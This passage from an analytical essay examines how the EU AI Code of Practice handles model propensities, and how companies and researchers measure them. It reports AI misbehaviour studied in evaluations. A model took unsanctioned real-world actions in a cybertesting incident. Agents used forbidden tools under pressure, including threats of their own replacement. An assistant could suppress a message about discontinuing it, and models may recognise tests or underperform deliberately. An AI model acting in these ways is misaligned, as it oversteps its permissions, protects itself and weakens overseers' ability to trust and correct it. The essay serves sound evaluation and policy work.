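The drafters favoured that reading. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs call specificity to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the definition and urge the Commission to say clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to those capabilities. Their immediate concern was how many companies the rules would cover. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing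 threshold within a few years. The statement is good evidence of what the drafters meant, but their request suggests that they did not consider the matter settled.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) had objected to the narrow reading in March 2025. It argued that a model must already pass one test to count as advanced enough for the stricter rules, and that the narrow reading adds a second test for each of the model's risks. CDT also argued that the most advanced models are likely to underlie many products, so one model's bias could spread to all of them, and that Recital 110 links systemic risk to this kind of reach.

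The argument from reach is a good reason to regulate such bias, but it doesn't fit the definition well. Article 3(65) mentions reach separately, as one way for a risk to have a significant impact, so reach alone can't make a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. CDT has a stronger reply, which accepts the narrow reading but disputes the facts. It cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. Where bias grows with capability, weaker models don't pose the same risk, but many other biases may not grow with capability.

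The drafts moved towards the narrow reading. The second draft, from December 2024, named "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as one of five selected systemic risks. It was the only one of the five that the draft attributed to "model propensities", and the examples included automated decisions affecting large numbers of people. The third draft moved discrimination to an optional list, on the grounds that other laws could address it better. CDT replied that those laws leave gaps. For example, most of the AI Act's fundamental-rights duties apply to finished AI systems rather than the models inside them, and the Digital Services Act's risk assessments cover only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

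Discrimination is not among the final text's four specified risks. Companies still have to consider it, because non-discrimination is among the examples they must draw on when listing possible risks, and discriminatory bias is a listed propensity. They may conclude that it isn't a systemic risk. If a company decides that it is, Measure 4.1 lets it set other criteria for what is acceptable where tiers are unsuitable, which it can't do for the specified risks. It could then judge discrimination by the rate of biased decisions, without a capability threshold.

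### How signatories use propensities

Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Much of what outsiders know about their practice comes from documents the companies publish under their own policies.

One early framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025, did set a threshold on a propensity. It made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. This limit was very lenient, but it shows that a company can make release depend on a measured propensity.

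Companies also report propensities after something goes wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (about 21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The Institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. Because the figure comes from one version under unusual conditions, it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see such behaviour. But the Code's definition of a model generally includes versions with few safeguards, so a company can't dismiss the result just because safeguards were off.

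Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines evidence about capabilities and propensities. To argue that the risk from misaligned models is low, it claims that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without being noticed) and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone undiscovered. It bases the second claim on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. One limitation it lists is that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale", which would make earlier models a poor guide to later ones.

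The evaluation group METR has reviewed several of these arguments. In October 2025, its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's claim that sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR was reassured partly by Opus 4's limited capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar judgement about much stronger models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively light and based only on Anthropic's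 internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

Anthropic's capability argument gets weaker with each stronger model, and the evidence about propensities is not yet good enough to replace it. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined a different danger, that models could greatly speed up AI research. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

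## How propensities are measured

The Code applies the same elicitation rule to capabilities and propensities. Elicitation is technical work, such as prompting, fine-tuning or adding tools, that brings out what a model can do or tends to do. In the Glossary, Samwald and colleagues define its purpose as measuring the "full range" of a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and/or effects. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of testers bringing out too little (under-elicitation).

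This makes sense for capabilities, because a capability is the most a model can do. If a model solves a hard problem once in five attempts, it can solve it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of companies reporting "pass@5" results from tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These results count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

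A propensity is how often a model behaves a certain way across situations, so counting whether the behavior appears in any of several attempts would overstate it. A model that lies in 5% of conversations would lie at least once in about 23% of batches of five. Fine-tuning can distort the measurement even more. A company that trains an honest model on thousands of lies will get a dishonest one, but the training will have created that propensity. The experiment would mainly show how easily a customer with fine-tuning access could make the model dishonest.

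### Typical rates and worst cases

Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match both the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use. For propensities, these requirements lead to different test conditions, because misusers will look for the conditions in which the model behaves worst, while expected use consists mostly of ordinary conditions.

For example, suppose an accounting agent falsifies a figure in 0.1% of routine runs and in 20% of runs where a manager presses it to meet a deadline. If 1% of all runs involve such pressure, the overall rate is about 0.3%. If 10% do, it is about 2.1%. The worst-case rate is 20%. All these figures are correct for the same agent, and the Code doesn't specify which one to report.

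The Code gives some hints about which rate to report. Appendix 3.1 requires external validity, meaning test results should be a usable proxy for behaviour outside the test. That favours a typical rate. But Measure 7.3 also requires the company to describe how scores compare across evaluation settings, so reporting only the 0.3% would leave out something the AI Office should see. It is probably best to report the rate for each condition, along with an estimate of how common the condition is. If the estimate is wrong, anyone can recalculate the overall rate.

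Which rate matters more depends on the harm. False expense figures add up, so their average rate is a good guide to the damage. One bad run may be enough for an agent to shut down a power grid, and an attacker could create the pressure on purpose.

A worst-case rate also depends on how hard testers look for bad behaviour. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated settings. In one, an assistant that selects messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. The first versions of the tests typically produced no bad behaviour, so the researchers changed the settings until some appeared.

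They warn that this can mislead. Suppose testers threaten a model with replacement and rewrite the scenario until the model misbehaves. If they then remove the threat, the misbehaviour will probably become rarer, but this doesn't show that the model was protecting itself. The testers tuned the scenario with the threat in place, so almost any change would have made the misbehaviour rarer. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tuned their settings on randomly chosen models and combinations of conditions.

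They also recommend measuring how much a condition changes behaviour, alongside or instead of the absolute rate. They compare odds because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change than one from 50% to 54%. In the accounting example, pressure multiplies the odds of a false figure by about 250. Of the twelve conditions they varied, some of the largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with what people wanted, and explicitly discouraging actions that people would disapprove of. "Strategic" conditions, such as a threat of replacement, explained about as much of the behaviour as non-strategic ones, such as irrelevant filler text.

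This method is better than a simple rate for finding out why a model misbehaves. But Measure 3.4 requires companies to estimate the probability of harm. They still need absolute rates for that, because an odds ratio alone doesn't give a probability.

The language of a test can affect its results. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested eight models on 18 value dilemmas in English and one other language. Changing the language shifted the models' choice rates by about 20 percentage points on average. The EU has 24 official languages, so a company that tests only in English could miss substantial differences in how its model behaves in the others.

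### Too little and too much

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have proposed a mathematical model of propensities, adapted from the statistics of school exams. In the standard exam model, the probability of success on a question is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a sets how sharply success rises with ability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns any number into a probability. More ability always helps.

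More of a propensity doesn't always help. Suppose an agent can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A reckless agent takes the third and an overly cautious one takes the first. Success therefore requires a level of risk aversion between a lower limit L and an upper limit U:

P = A × σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ))

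Here θ is the agent's risk aversion. The first σ term rises as θ passes the lower limit, the second falls as θ passes the upper limit U, and A scales the curve. If no level of θ is too high, U is infinite. The second term and A then both equal 1, and the formula reduces to the exam model for capabilities.

For the gamble, the band runs from −3 to 1. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues normalise the curve so that it peaks at exactly 1 and is close to 0.5 at the limits. They do this by replacing a with a + e<sup>1/r</sup> − 1, where r is half the width of the band, and choosing A to fit. With a = 1, the probability of success is about 1.00 at −1, the middle of the band, 0.54 at the upper limit and 0.04 at 3.

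Most of the Code's propensities need only an upper limit. For example, no ordinary task requires a minimum of lawlessness, so the lower limit L is minus infinity and the curve only falls as lawlessness increases. Using both limits is more useful for hallucination, because a model that answers only when it is certain will withhold many correct answers.

The researchers tested twelve language models on four traits: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion and "ultracrepidarianism" (the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about). They wrote about 250 easy questions for each trait, so that lack of ability would rarely explain a wrong answer, and used GPT-4.1 to estimate each question's band. They then used system prompts to push each model to seven levels of the trait, from −3 to +3. The measured level usually followed the prompted level closely, with a correlation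 of at least 0.9. Exceptions included a Nemotron model whose measured introversion barely followed the prompts (a correlation of 0.12). Without any prompt, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, which is extremely reckless.

More importantly, the researchers tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They trained a classifier using the capabilities each question demands, then added the question's propensity bands. They measured accuracy with a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On 360 reading questions, half of them unanswerable from the passage provided, adding propensities usually raised the score by 0.02 or 0.03. On existing benchmarks that the classifier hadn't seen in training, the average gain was 0.019. These gains are small, though the researchers expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks.

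The experiments also don't closely match the Code's concerns. The traits are mostly harmless, and when a model acts recklessly because a prompt told it to, its behavior is partly evidence that it follows instructions. The method also gives each model a single value of θ per trait, whereas the accounting agent above has quite different rates with and without a deadline. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues acknowledge that two numbers might describe a model better than one.

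The battery by Romero and colleagues applies the same method to its 28 traits, with a scoring guide and about 300 questions for each. Some of these traits, including need for power and Machiavellianism, are closer to the Code's list. The release contained the test materials but no measurements of any model's propensities. The researchers checked the questions by having a second AI model judge each one's band without seeing the intended band. Its answer matched the intended band exactly for 30.5% of questions, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%, which is good enough for rough profiles but not for fine distinctions. Because every question's band extends to one end of the scale, a single question can detect too much of a trait or too little, but not both.

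### Agents under pressure

Multiple-choice questions show what a model says it would do, while *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests what agents do when they have a forbidden shortcut. In each scenario, an agent has a task and two tools that are both supposed to complete it. For example, an agent that needs to read some logs can use one tool to request them properly or another that gives it extra access rights. The agent's instructions prohibit the second tool and describe the damage that using it would do.

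The safe tool always fails, and the system tells the agent that the fault lies elsewhere. The agent then receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages about pressures such as a deadline, financial losses or its own replacement. It can give up at any stage, but the next message still arrives. The scenario counts against the agent if it uses the forbidden tool even once. The benchmark has 979 scenarios, each with six kinds of pressure. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gaining resources).

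The table shows how often four of the twelve models used the forbidden tool. The last column covers tests in which the researchers gave that tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning.

| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
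| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Without pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash looked safer than o4-mini, but under pressure it was about five times as likely as o4-mini to use the forbidden tool. A company that compared the two models only without pressure would have chosen the less safe one for work under pressure. When asked, the models correctly answered in over 99% of scenarios that they were not allowed to use the tool.

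The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% probably overstates the effect of pressure, because each message also gives the agent another chance to break the rule. An agent unaffected by pressure, with a 5% chance of breaking the rule at each of 13 stages, would score 5% at the first stage and 49% by the end. Sehwag and colleagues found that many violations came immediately after a pressure message, including over 90% of GPT-4o's. That suggests the messages mattered, but a neutral reminder might have had some effect too. A control group that received twelve neutral messages would help show how much of the rise was due to pressure.

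Sehwag and colleagues also conclude that propensity is largely independent of capability. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the benchmark score and a general chatbot ranking was only about 0.10. This supports testing the two separately, but twelve models are too few to rule out a fairly strong positive or negative correlation. All twelve date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

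Other tests also leave a forbidden action available. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) includes a customer-service test in which the software deliberately doesn't enforce the company's policy. An agent breaks the policy if it makes a forbidden change, but it can always pass the customer to a human instead, which doesn't count as a violation. Its violations therefore show a propensity.

EU-Agent-Bench, a benchmark from 2025, most closely matches the Code's entry on lawlessness. It gives agents ordinary requests that they can carry out legally or illegally under EU law, in areas such as data protection and discrimination, and compares their actions with a rubric that cites the relevant legislation. Users don't ask for anything illegal in these tests, so any violation is the agent's own choice.

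### Do ordinary benchmarks test propensities?

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined how well six well-known benchmarks cover the Code. They used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions by the capabilities and propensities each one tests. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions fell under hallucination and 31.2% under lack of reliability, though a question could fall under several categories. No questions covered collusion or conflict with other AI systems, and only 15 covered goal-pursuing or power-seeking. The list they used has nine propensities, like the Code's third draft, while the final text has ten.

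These figures greatly overstate how well propensities are covered. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The exam gives a model no option to say it doesn't know, so under the could-have-done-otherwise test, a wrong answer from a model that doesn't know shows only a lack of knowledge. Prandi and colleagues themselves warn that treating such errors as hallucinations conflates ignorance with making things up.

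The AI model that sorted the questions labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, as tests of a tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways. It gave the hallucination label to the same number and the reliability label to 1,855. Prandi and colleagues take this as a sign that the exam covers harmful deployment well, but it seems more likely that the model was applying the same few labels to almost every hard question.

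Discriminatory bias is better covered because a specialised benchmark, BBQ, tests whether a model relies on stereotypes in ambiguous situations. A factual question can also test a propensity if the tester first establishes what the model believes. MASK, the benchmark in xAI's release threshold, does this with a neutral question about a claim before applying any pressure, so ignorance can't explain why a model gives in.

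### When a model recognises the test

All these methods rely on a model behaving in tests much as it does in use. This is less likely if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 5% of all other situations. Its measured rate of misbehaviour would be 0.5%, a tenth of its rate in use. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

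If a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use. The results may still be accurate, since a model can recognise a test and behave as usual. Bad behaviour is more reliable evidence, because a model that misbehaves even when it recognises a test is unlikely to behave better in real use.

The Code addresses part of this problem. Appendix 3.2 requires techniques that minimise the risk of models being deceptive during evaluations, for example by deliberately underperforming. The Glossary suggests documenting how a test differs from real conditions. More realistic tests should help, but a more capable model may notice smaller differences.

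Monitoring after release avoids some of these difficulties because it covers real use. It can show how common pressured situations are, the number missing from the accounting example. It can also catch rare behaviour. If an agent falsifies a figure in 0.1% of runs, a test of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of finding no cases, while a million real runs would contain about 1,000 cases. Measure 3.5 suggests privacy-preserving logs for this purpose, and requires companies that build their own products on a model to monitor the model in those products.

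Monitoring after release finds only the behaviour that someone detects, so well-hidden deception may never appear in the figures. The company also sees little of what models do when people download them and run them on their own computers. By the time a company finds a dangerous propensity this way, the model may already have done harm. Monitoring can therefore correct a company's estimates, but it can't replace testing before release.
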